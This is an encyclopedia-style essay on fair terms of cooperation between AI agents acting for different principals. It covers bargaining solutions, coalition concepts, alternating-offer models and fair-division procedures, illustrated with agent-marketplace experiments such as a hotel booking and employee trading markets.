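# Fairness in cooperation between AI agents

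## The problem of fair terms between agents without a shared community

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions towards a goal with some independence, often on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When two agents can achieve more together than apart, they have to settle how to share the gains and the costs. Researchers who study fairness between AI agents ask which terms are defensible, drawing on game theory, mechanism design (the study of rules that turn what people report or do into an outcome) and moral philosophy. The question is hardest when different developers built the agents and the principals have never met.

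A traveller asks a personal agent to book a hotel room. The hotel's agent comes from another developer and runs on a different software framework. The traveller has a maximum price, the hotel has a minimum, and neither wants to disclose their limit. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the information-technology company Cognizant, describes a demonstration of this case. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) gives figures for a similar sale, of a holiday package. The buyer will pay up to $1,000 and the seller will accept $910 or more. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, so they have $90 to share. An arbiter, which is fixed code that receives both limits in private, sets the price at the midpoint of $955, and each side gains $45.

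The midpoint is one reasonable-looking rule, and a programmer chose it. Two agents haggling without the arbiter could settle at $920 or $990 and both still come out ahead. The midpoint also ignores need, though a small inn may need the money far more than its guest does. And it depends on limits that the parties state themselves, so a buyer who claimed a ceiling of $940 would pay $925.

Cognizant's cases are demonstrations, and Cognizant wrote in September 2026 that agents able to complete transactions by themselves "are not practical yet". In a narrower setting, though, agents have already traded real goods on behalf of different principals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified market that the AI developer ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. The company's model, Claude, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents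 running on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Both experiments are easy cases, since every agent ran on a Claude model and every principal was a colleague.

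### Why cooperation does not settle the division

Research on cooperation often starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tests language models on a version where the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. Every model in the study always defected when the game was played only once. Getting players to cooperate in this game is hard, but it is clear what cooperating would mean.

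The hotel booking poses a different difficulty, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) isolates in a small game. The game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The options B and S could also stand for two delivery schedules that two companies' agents must choose between. Each agent picks B or S without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is Agent 1's payoff and the second is Agent 2's.

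| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how well an outcome serves an agent's preferences. Their zero and unit are arbitrary unless something fixes them. If we multiply Agent 2's numbers by four, the outcomes become (4, 4) for B and (2, 8) for S. Neither agent's preferences have changed, but B now looks equal and S lopsided, the reverse of before. Saying that Agent 1 gains more from B than Agent 2 does is an interpersonal comparison, which means putting both agents' gains on a common scale, and the table alone doesn't justify doing that.

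An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Both agents playing B is an equilibrium, because Agent 1 would drop from 4 to 0 by switching and Agent 2 from 1 to 0. Both playing S is another, for the same reason. In a third, the agents randomise independently, with Agent 1 playing B two-thirds of the time and Agent 2 one-third of the time. They then mismatch in five rounds out of nine and receive average payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for each of them than settling on either B or S. Equilibrium is therefore a weak test of an arrangement, since it shows only that the arrangement would hold, and some arrangements that would hold are ones nobody should want.

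An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off. (4, 1) and (2, 2) are both Pareto-optimal. So is (3, 1.5), the average payoff if the agents watch the same coin and both play B on heads and S on tails. A game like this, with several Pareto-optimal agreements over which the parties' preferences conflict, is a bargaining problem.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). In the earlier example, the traveller would get another hotel and the hotel would perhaps have an empty room. The disagreement point strongly affects the terms. If Agent 1 could earn 3 with another partner, it would no longer accept 2 for playing S, and the best Agent 2 could hope for would be the coin. Views of fairness differ on whether a party with a better fallback *deserves* better terms.

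A symmetric version of the game is much easier to settle. If B gave the agents (3, 2) and S gave them (2, 3), a fair coin would give each agent 2.5 on average, and Stastny and colleagues point out that this would be acceptable under every impartial standard, meaning any standard that ignores which party is which. Impartiality can also rule out some outcomes in asymmetric games. No impartial standard ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10), because swapping the parties in (1, 11) gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). In the asymmetric game above, however, impartial standards disagree. Maximising the total utility favours B, maximising the worse-off agent's utility favours S, and maximising the product of the two utilities favours the coin.

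This can lead to normative disagreement, a conflict between parties who each follow a defensible but different standard of fairness. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without consulting each other. If one company trains Agent 1 to maximise the total payoff and the other trains Agent 2 to protect whoever is worse off, Agent 1 plays B, Agent 2 plays S, and both get nothing. If the standards are swapped, each agent plays the option that suits the other better and they still get nothing, so this failure can occur without greed and even with goodwill on both sides.

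### What a shared community supplies

People face bargaining problems all the time, but a shared community has usually solved part of the problem for them already. Such a community is a lasting group whose members have common norms, a common history, mutual dependence and usually a common authority. Precedent shows what others accepted in the same position. People who demand too much damage their reputations, and courts enforce contracts. People who depend on one another and expect to live side by side for decades also have reason not to press every advantage. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) reviews research on how reciprocity, reputation, social norms, police and courts sustain human cooperation. Baumann notes that these supports bring problems of their own, because every member of a group would rather let someone else enforce its norms.

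"No shared community" means only that these supports are missing or weak between AI agents of different origin. The agents may well speak the same language, and the traveller and the innkeeper may be fellow citizens with a court nearby.

The agents most plainly lack lasting lives and mutual dependence. An agent that books a room may run only until it has the booking, and it needs nothing further from the hotel's agent. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this makes cooperation harder. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner, and that each player answers a defection by defecting ever after. The expected value of steady cooperation is then 2/(1 − δ), and that of a betrayal is 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as betrayal only if δ is at least one half, so two agents that will probably never meet again lack this reason to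 cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition produced cooperation among language models, but that it deteriorated drastically once the partners varied. Current agents are also less skilled at working as peers. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they work together efficiently when one can treat another like a software tool with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they must treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers.

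Agents without a shared community still have some precedent to draw on, because language models learn human conventions from human writing. In one of the *Project Deal* exchanges, a seller's agent wanted about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65. The buyer's agent accepted at once. But both agents were copies of one model, and it is less clear that agents from rival developers would use the same convention. Splitting the difference also rewards whoever opens with the more extreme offer, which is why people who know each other tend to discourage extreme opening offers.

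Courts can also help in part, since the law applies to the principals, but it fits the agents badly. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news article, compares the arrangement to the mandate, a contract in the French civil code by which one person empowers another to act in their name, only within set limits. An AI agent cannot be a party to such a contract because it is not a person. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In the meantime, the companies that design the agents write the rules. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* It has also considered digitally signed documents that would let an agent prove what its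 user told it to do. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article on the same report, describes this as a problem with no clear model to follow. Even good norms from one developer would govern only that developer's agents.

Of these supports, engineers could most readily build reputation and enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues tested both. In their reputation condition, an agent sees a new partner's past conduct and how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Baumann cautions that reputation helps only if it is accurate and widely known. For software, this requires an identity that the operator cannot simply discard. In place of a court, Tewolde and colleagues offered mediation and contracts. A mediator plays on behalf of every agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all can read beforehand. Under contracts, agents pay each other according to what they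 do. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation between capable models.

Such institutions would help a great deal, but they would not alone make the terms fair. Suppose that the payoffs in the running example are sums of money, and that a contract obliges Agent 1 to pay Agent 2 whenever both play B. The agents then have 5 units to share, and any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than playing S together. The contract removes the reason to play S, but it does not settle whether the payment should be 1.1 or 1.9, so the agents still face the original problem, now with more money to divide. Human communities settle such matters partly by enforcement and partly by a shared sense of what each party is due, and the contract provides only the enforcement.

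### Three questions and six views

People who argue about whether a deal between agents was fair may be asking different questions. They may be asking about the *division*, such as whether $955 is the right price or (2, 2) the right outcome. They may be asking about the *procedure*, and whether the rules gave each side a proper chance regardless of the outcome. Or they may be asking *who* is owed fairness: the agents, their principals or people outside the deal.

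The answers can conflict. A fair coin in the running example treats the agents alike, yet someone who thinks that only (2, 2) is a fair division must say that this fair procedure gives the wrong result half the time. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran trial markets alongside the real one and, in those trials, secretly gave some employees a weaker model by lot. A stronger agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold the same bike, for the same owner and to the same buyer, for $38. The lottery treated the employees alike, but the haggling that followed was hardly an equal contest. Had the sale been real, the $27 difference would have been a loss to the owner rather than to the model, which has no use for the money.

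Six views of fairness give these questions different weight. The first treats fairness as the solution to a bargaining problem, in which a formula determines the division based on the parties' utilities and their disagreement point. On the second, terms are fair if the rules of interaction that produced them treat the agents properly, for instance by making truthful reporting each agent's best strategy. On the contractarian view, fair terms are those that self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. On the contractualist view, they are those that parties seeking to justify themselves to one another could accept, or could not reasonably reject. A fifth view holds that standards of fairness depend on the practices of a community and have little content outside one. The last holds that agents are go-betweens and that the requirements of fairness exist for the sake of the people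 they represent.

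## Fairness as a solution to a bargaining problem

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for any bargaining problem. The mathematician John Nash proposed the first one in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He listed a few general conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet, and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. On the first view of fairness, the fair agreement is the one that such a rule picks.

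The case for this view is strongest when the agents are strangers. To apply the rule, an agent or an arbiter needs only each party's preferences and the disagreement point. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent have both, regardless of who built them. The axioms require, for example, that an agreement waste no possible gains and treat identical positions alike, and they don't refer to customs or history. A program can compute the answer, and either side can check it. If fairness consists in meeting the axioms, two agents can treat each other fairly without shared customs or a shared history.

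Nash wrote of "fair bargains", although he presented his solution as what two rational parties should each expect to gain. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, separates these two uses of a bargaining solution. Economists can use it to predict what bargainers will agree on, or to advise them as an arbitrator would. A theory of fairness needs a solution that can be used for advice, though some of the theory's support comes from prediction.

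### Four solutions and one lottery

Nash derived utilities from choices between lotteries. In the running example, Agent 1's payoffs of 4 for B and 2 for S mean that it is indifferent between S for certain and an even chance of B or nothing. Agent 2, with payoffs of 1 for B and 2 for S, is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of S or nothing. Each agent therefore values the other's favourite half as much as its own, regardless of the units used for utility.

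The approach needs more information than each agent's ranking of outcomes. Kıbrıs cites a proof by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for two agents and a continuous range of agreements, such as prices. It shows that any rule using only the agents' rankings must either let one agent dictate the outcome or always return disagreement. The approach therefore needs agents whose choices between gambles are consistent enough to yield utilities, and not every trained system will meet that condition.

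Let x₁ and x₂ be the agents' utilities under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. Let m₁ and m₂ be the highest utility each agent could get under any agreement that leaves neither worse off than at the disagreement point. The last two columns give the results for the running example, before and after multiplying Agent 2's utilities by four.

| Solution | Rule | Original units | Agent 2 × 4 |
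|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Highest payoffs with (x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 6) |
| Egalitarian | Highest payoffs with x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Utilitarian | Maximise x₁ + x₂ | (4, 1) | (2, 8) |

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. The egalitarian solution, which equalises gains, goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of utilities and ignores the disagreement point.

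To get the original figures, suppose that a public lottery picks B with probability p and S otherwise, and that both agents follow it. Agent 1's average payoff is then 2 + 2p, and Agent 2's is 2 − p. The total is 4 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so the utilitarian solution is B. Agent 2 gets less than Agent 1 unless p = 0, so the egalitarian solution is S. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = ½, so Nash's solution is a fair coin. Its product is 4.5, compared with 4 for B or S alone. The coin also satisfies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because it gives each agent three quarters of its maximum, which is 4 for Agent 1 and 2 for Agent 2.

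Changing the disagreement point can change the solution. If Agent 2 could earn 1 elsewhere, Nash's solution would move from the coin to S. If instead Agent 1 could earn 2 elsewhere, Nash's solution would move to B. The utilitarian solution would stay at (4, 1) even if Agent 2 could earn 1.5 elsewhere, so Agent 2 would refuse it. Whether fallbacks and threats should affect the solution in this way is a question for the contractarian view.

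### Two AI systems and no common scale

Multiplying Agent 2's utilities by four only changes their units, but it makes the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions swap outcomes. The total becomes 10 − 2p, which is highest at S, and only B now gives equal gains. Nash's product is four times as large at every p, so it is still highest at the coin, and the fractions in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule stay the same. These two solutions are scale invariant, which means that changing the zero or unit of either agent's utilities does not change the agreement they pick.

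Interpersonal comparisons are difficult but not hopeless, because people have similar bodies and needs. Most observers would agree that a meal does more for a starving person than for someone who has just eaten. Two AI systems have no such shared background to fix a common unit. One developer may score outcomes from 0 to 1 in training and another from 0 to 100, and the agents may still have the same preferences. If these agents maximised the sum of their scores, the agent with the larger numbers would get its way in almost every conflict. If they equalised their gains, a gain of 1 on the 0 to 100 scale would count for as much as complete success on the 0 to 1 scale. Either way, the division would depend on the scales the developers happened to use, even if neither developer had bargaining in mind.

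Nash's solution avoids this problem, and it is arguably also a compromise. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution* (2023), Rachmilevitch recalls another result of Shapley's, that Nash's is the only scale-invariant solution whose outcome is both utilitarian and egalitarian under some choice of units. In the running example, doubling Agent 2's utilities gives these units, so that B gives (4, 2) and S gives (2, 4). Every lottery between them then has a total of 6, and the coin gives each agent 3. But these units come from the calculation, not from evidence that the two agents really gain equally from the coin, so the result shouldn't persuade anyone who wanted equal gains in some independent sense.

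Money may seem to supply the missing scale. Nash pointed out that money can often stand in for utility when each additional dollar is worth about the same to a party over the range at stake, and that both sides then make the same money profit. In the sale of the holiday package, with $90 to share, this gives the arbiter's price of $955, so axioms support the programmer's rule.

Suppose that the seller is a small inn, for which the first dollars of profit matter more than later ones, and that its utility is the square root of its profit. It would be indifferent between $22.50 for certain and an even chance of $90 and otherwise nothing. If the inn's profit is g, Nash's product is √g × (90 − g), which peaks at g = 30, so the price falls from $955 to $940. The Kalai-Smorodinsky price is about $944. Kıbrıs reports the general result that, under both solutions, a party gains when its opponent becomes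 more averse to risk. The inn therefore gets less of the money even though it needs it more. The objection that need should strengthen the inn's claim depends on comparing what a dollar does for the inn with what it does for the guest, and a scale-invariant solution does not allow that comparison. I think this is the most serious drawback of doing without a common scale.

### The choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

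Nash's proof uses four axioms, and three of them are enough to settle the running example: Pareto optimality, scale invariance, and symmetry, which requires equal gains wherever swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged. Scale invariance allows us to double Agent 2's utilities, which makes the game symmetric. The agreement must then be Pareto-optimal and give both agents equal gains, and only the coin does both. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies the same three axioms, so it also selects the coin.

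The fourth axiom, contraction independence, is more controversial. It requires the rule to pick the same agreement even if some of the other agreements become impossible. Nash argued that if two parties consider an agreement fair, they should be willing to promise not to seek any agreement outside some smaller set that contains it.

Suppose two agents divide 10 units of computing time, each unit is worth 1 to whichever agent uses it, and both get nothing without an agreement. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give (5, 5). The utilitarian solution gives no definite answer, because every division adds up to 10. Now suppose Agent 2 can use at most 5 units. Nash's solution remains (5, 5), because the cap removes only divisions that it had not chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is now 10 for Agent 1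 and 5 for Agent 2. The result is (6.67, 3.33), or two thirds of each agent's maximum.

It is hard to say which answer is fairer. With (5, 5), Agent 2 gets all the time it can use, while Agent 1 gets half of what it can use. With (6.67, 3.33), Agent 2 loses time it could have used, merely because it can use less in total than Agent 1.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if new agreements become possible and the other party's maximum stays the same, a party must not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this axiom. Suppose the agents can choose only (10, 0), (7, 3), (0, 5) or a lottery over these. Nash's solution is (7, 3), with a product of 21. If every other division then becomes possible, with Agent 2 still capped at 5, Nash's solution moves to (5, 5). Agent 1 loses 2 units even though all the earlier agreements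 are still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.36, 3.18) to (6.67, 3.33), so both agents gain.

But under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an agent can still end up with less when new outcomes become possible. If Agent 2's cap is removed, its maximum rises from 5 to 10, the solution moves from (6.67, 3.33) to (5, 5), and Agent 1 is worse off. The solution therefore violates strong monotonicity, the requirement that new possibilities never leave any agent with less. Stastny and colleagues credit the solution with a property of this kind, but the example contradicts them, and Kıbrıs states that the solution lacks it.

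The egalitarian solution does satisfy strong monotonicity, but it sometimes wastes resources. If Agent 2 could use only 4 units, each agent would get 4 and 2 units would go unused. Giving those 2 units to Agent 1 would avoid the waste, but then lifting the cap would again reduce Agent 1's share, from 6 to 5.

| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
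| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with even tie-breaking |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

For two agents, Nash's solution is the only one with the first four properties. If individual monotonicity replaces contraction independence, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one. Both are scale invariant, so requiring scale invariance does not settle the choice between them.

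### More than two agents

Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties, but with more than two, his solution may not lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Suppose that three agents hold a lottery for a job that is worth 10 to Agent 1, 6 to Agent 2 and 1 to Agent 3. The utilitarian solution always gives the job to Agent 1. The egalitarian solution usually gives it to Agent 3, so that each agent's expected value is about 0.79. Nash's solution gives each agent a one-in-three chance, so Agent 2's expected value is 2, which is more than under either of the other solutions. Rachmilevitch shows that this cannot happen with two parties, where Nash's solution always lies between the other two.

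A larger complication arises when some agents can strike a deal without the rest. Suppose a second seller offers the same holiday package and would also accept $910. The buyer and either seller can create a gain of $90 by themselves. Because the buyer wants only one package, including the other seller adds nothing to that gain, and the two sellers create no gain without the buyer. Nash's solution for three parties would compare an agreement among all of them with no agreement at all, and would give each $30. But the buyer and one seller could each get more by leaving and sharing the $90 between them.

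The *core* is the set of divisions that no group of agents could improve on by acting alone. The buyer and the first seller could make $90 without the second seller, so they must together get at least that much, which leaves nothing for the second seller. By the same reasoning, nothing is left for the first. The only division in the core therefore gives the buyer the whole $90, at a price of $910, and the seller who supplies the package gains nothing from the sale.

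The *Shapley value* instead bases each agent's share on its contribution. It pays each agent the amount its arrival adds to the total gain, averaged over every order in which the agents could arrive. Three agents can arrive in six orders. The buyer adds $90 in the four orders where it doesn't arrive first, so its share is $60. Each seller adds $90 only in the one order where it arrives second, right after the buyer, so its share is $15. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole gain, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and gives each agent the sum of its separate shares when games are combined.

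One seller would receive $15 for a package it never sold. That may be a reasonable reward for being available, but the division isn't stable, because the buyer and the other seller get only $75 between them and could have $90 by trading without the first seller. The Shapley value is most useful where something holds the agents to the division, such as a contract to share the cost of a common service. AI agents in an open marketplace can change partners quickly, so the core seems a more realistic guide to which divisions will last there.

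Sometimes no division is stable. If any two of three agents could complete a job worth $90, a stable division would have to give every pair at least $90, which would take $135 in total. The core is therefore empty, and under any division two agents could gain by excluding the third. The Shapley value is still $30 each. In this form, the core and the Shapley value also assume that the agents can pay each other in a common currency, so they do not solve the problem of interpersonal comparison.

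### Patience in the alternating-offers model

A theory of fairness for self-interested agents would be better supported if such agents reached its terms on their own. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash derived the same solution from axioms and from a model of the negotiation, and wrote that each approach "helps to justify and clarify the other". The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model of this kind in 1982.

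In Rubinstein's model, two agents divide a sum of 1. Agent 1 proposes a division and Agent 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, Agent 2 makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating until one accepts, with no deadline. A unit that arrives one period later is worth only β₁ to Agent 1 and β₂ to Agent 2, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and a higher number means more patience.

Let x be Agent 1's share when Agent 1 proposes, and y its share when Agent 2 proposes. A proposer has to offer only as much as the other would get by refusing and waiting a period. Agent 1 therefore offers 1 − x = β₂(1 − y), and Agent 2 offers y = β₁x. Together these equations give

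x = (1 − β₂) / (1 − β₁β₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat it would not carry out, and that the agents agree to the first offer.

If both agents have a patience of 0.9, Agent 1 gets about 0.53 and Agent 2 about 0.47, so making the first offer gives Agent 1 a small advantage. At 0.99 the advantage almost disappears. If Agent 1's patience is 0.9 and Agent 2's is 0.8, Agent 1 gets about 0.71. When offers follow each other very quickly, only relative impatience matters, and an agent that loses value from delay twice as fast as its partner gets one third of the sum.

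As Kıbrıs reports, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the agents become more patient. If some agents are more patient than others, the result is a weighted version, which raises each agent's gain to a power representing its bargaining strength before multiplying the gains. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches an equal split with a different model, in which each party chooses how tough to be and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. But Rasmusen notes that no such model has become standard for more than two parties.

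These results support equal division only between equals. Nash explained the symmetry axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill, and that assumption fails when a strong model haggles with a weak one, as in Anthropic's trial markets. Patience may also differ. A software agent may not mind waiting, but a traveller who needs a room tonight does. In Rubinstein's model, a hotel that can wait until tomorrow gets the better price. The model explains why the traveller would accept that price, but gives no reason to think that people in a hurry deserve less.

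### Are the axioms a moral choice in disguise?

A sceptic could object that the axioms already contain moral opinions, which the proofs merely restate as theorems. A theorist who requires scale invariance has already decided that greater need gives the inn no greater claim, and one who also requires contraction independence has decided that Agent 2's cap should not reduce its share.

The objection is right that the moral choice lies in the axioms, but "merely" goes too far. People can accept a general condition without seeing what it commits them to, and few who accept Nash's four conditions would guess that they must maximise a product. Those who dislike the result have to say which condition they reject. The dispute over (5, 5) and (6.67, 3.33) then narrows to whether an agent may lose when new agreements become possible. Some conditions also matter less than they seem to. *Individual Rationality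 and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's result survives if Pareto optimality is replaced by the requirement that both parties do better than at the disagreement point, so someone who sees no moral value in efficiency can still arrive at Nash's solution. Equally patient agents in Rubinstein's model also approach the same division without any moral premise.

This reply does not show that fairness between agents needs *no* common life. Kıbrıs observes that different applications may call for different axioms, so someone has to decide which ones suit a hotel booking and which suit sharing computing time. Human communities often settle this by custom. Two developers would have to settle it deliberately, or their agents may meet with different solutions built in.

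The inputs also leave out facts such as who did the work. Suppose that Agent 1 did all the work of producing the 10 units, but that neither agent can use them without the other's consent. The utilities and the disagreement point are the same as if the agents had found the units, so all four solutions give the same answer as before. Economists call this reliance on utilities alone welfarism, and critics have long objected to it. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) shows that Nash's axioms can refer to goods and lotteries instead of utilities. The uniqueness result then needs one more condition, that preferences over impossible alternatives don't affect the solution. This answers the objection that the axioms are only about numbers, but effort still doesn't affect the solution unless it changes the disagreement point.

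Finally, the calculation requires true figures. Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, which is unlikely between agents from rival developers. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, two parties negotiate a tariff and report their own attitudes to risk to an arbiter, who applies Nash's solution. Each party does best by claiming not to mind risk, whatever its real attitude and whatever the other party reports. The small inn's agent could likewise raise the price from $940 back to $955 by concealing how much the sale matters to the inn.

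## Fairness as a property of the rules of interaction

The second view of fairness starts from the problem of false reports. Even if two agents disagree about what each is due and care only about their own results, a designer can give them rules under which neither can take advantage of the other. On this view, fairness belongs in the rules, and the agents themselves don't need to be fair.

The oldest rule of this kind is divide-and-choose. Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, must divide a week of computing time and network bandwidth. Each spreads 100 points over the two goods according to how much it values them. A puts 80 on compute and 20 on bandwidth, while B puts 60 and 40. Half of a good is worth half its points. If A divides, it can put 62.5% of the compute in one lot and everything else in the other, which makes each lot worth 50 points to A. B then takes the second lot, which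 is worth 62.5 points to B. A is guaranteed half the value by its own valuation whichever lot B takes, and B is guaranteed at least half by its own because it chooses. Neither has to trust the other, know its preferences or share its idea of fairness.

A guarantee that holds between strangers appeals to anyone who runs a platform for AI agents. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that a platform's designer may have little control over the agents' objectives. Developers can train or instruct their own agents to be considerate, but an open platform can't assume that every developer will do so, or that the instruction will survive pressure to perform better. But the designer can apply the same rules to every agent.

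### Proportionality and envy-freeness

A division among n agents is *proportional* if each gets at least 1/n of the total value, by its own valuation. It is *envy-free* if no agent would rather have another's share. If vᵢ(Xⱼ) is the value that agent i places on agent j's share, envy-freeness requires

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every i and j.

Both sides of the inequality use agent i's own scale. Multiplying all of A's values by four multiplies both sides by four, so it doesn't change whether A envies B. Envy-freeness therefore doesn't require comparing values across agents, whereas equalising gains does.

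When the agents share out everything and each values a share at the sum of its parts, an envy-free division is also proportional, because a share at least as good as every other is at least as good as the average. With two agents, a proportional division is also envy-free. With three, an agent could have a third of the total value and still envy another that has half.

Neither test determines a single division. If B gets all the bandwidth, A can have anything from 62.5% to 83.3% of the compute without either agent envying the other. Splitting each good in half is also envy-free but wasteful, since it gives each agent 50 points when both could have more. The tests also assume that the agents have equal claims, which is doubtful if A's company paid for most of the cluster. They help little with the hotel booking, where the parties start with different things and neither is owed half of everything.

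### Adjusted winner and the value of a lie

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure, called adjusted winner, that selects one envy-free division. Each good first goes to the agent that put more points on it, so A gets the compute (80 points) and B gets the bandwidth (40). The agent that is ahead then hands over goods until the totals are equal, beginning with the good for which the ratio of its own points to the other's is lowest. Here A has only compute to hand over. If A keeps a fraction f of it,

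80f = 40 + 60(1 − f),

so f = 100/140. A keeps 71.4% of the compute and each agent ends with 57.1 points. No other division is better for both.

*Fairness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2010) calls a division "equitable" if both agents feel they received the same percentage of the whole. Comparing the two agents this way relies only on the convention that all the goods together are worth 100 points to each. The result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution where the disagreement point is that both agents get nothing, since each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have.

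Now suppose that A reports 61 for compute and 39 for bandwidth. A still wins the compute but appears to value it less, so it hands over less of it to equalise the totals and keeps 82.6%. By the reported figures each agent has 50.4 points, so checking the calculation wouldn't reveal the lie. In truth A has 66.1 and B has 50.4. B still has slightly more than half and doesn't envy A, but it has 6.7 points fewer than if A had reported truthfully.

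B could try the same trick and report 79 and 21, expecting A to be truthful. If both lie, B appears to want the compute more. B gets 71.4% of it, A gets the bandwidth and the remaining compute, and each has 42.9 true points. Each envies the other, and if they swapped shares, each would have 57.1 points, the same as if both had reported truthfully. The procedure's guarantees apply to the reported values, so they protect the agents only as far as the reports are true.

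Lying profitably also requires some knowledge of the other agent. If A went slightly too far and reported 59 for compute, B would win it and A would end with 32.8 points. That risk deters an agent that knows nothing about its partner, but it is a weak safeguard between agents that have traded before.

### What honest reporting costs

Some rules remove the reason to lie. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if agents do best by reporting truthfully. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Bidding below the item's true value to the agent risks losing a good bargain, and bidding above it risks paying more than the item is worth.

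Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this auction with language models told to value an item at 40, 65 and 90. With truthful bids, the third agent wins, pays 65 and gains 25. Neither loser envies it, since at that price the second agent would gain nothing and the first would lose 25. An incentive-compatible rule like this one makes truthful bidding the best strategy, but it doesn't ensure that a model bids truthfully. In 30 auctions with one of Meta's Llama models, the winner bid exactly 90 every time. With an older, smaller Llama model, it did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The inexact bids did no harm here because the item always went to the agent that valued it most, but a bid of 100 would have lost money against a rival bidding 95. The preprint is rough and tests only two models.

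The auction also raises the question of who gets the 65. If the three agents owned the item jointly, they might want to divide the money equally. The second agent would then have a reason to bid 89, because raising the price would increase its share.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable in ordinary sales. Suppose that a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and that the possible limits overlap, so that a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Then no mechanism can have all of these properties:

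- the sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does;
- truthful reporting is an equilibrium;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to put in money.

The theorem covers free haggling too, because a truthful mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium of a haggling procedure.

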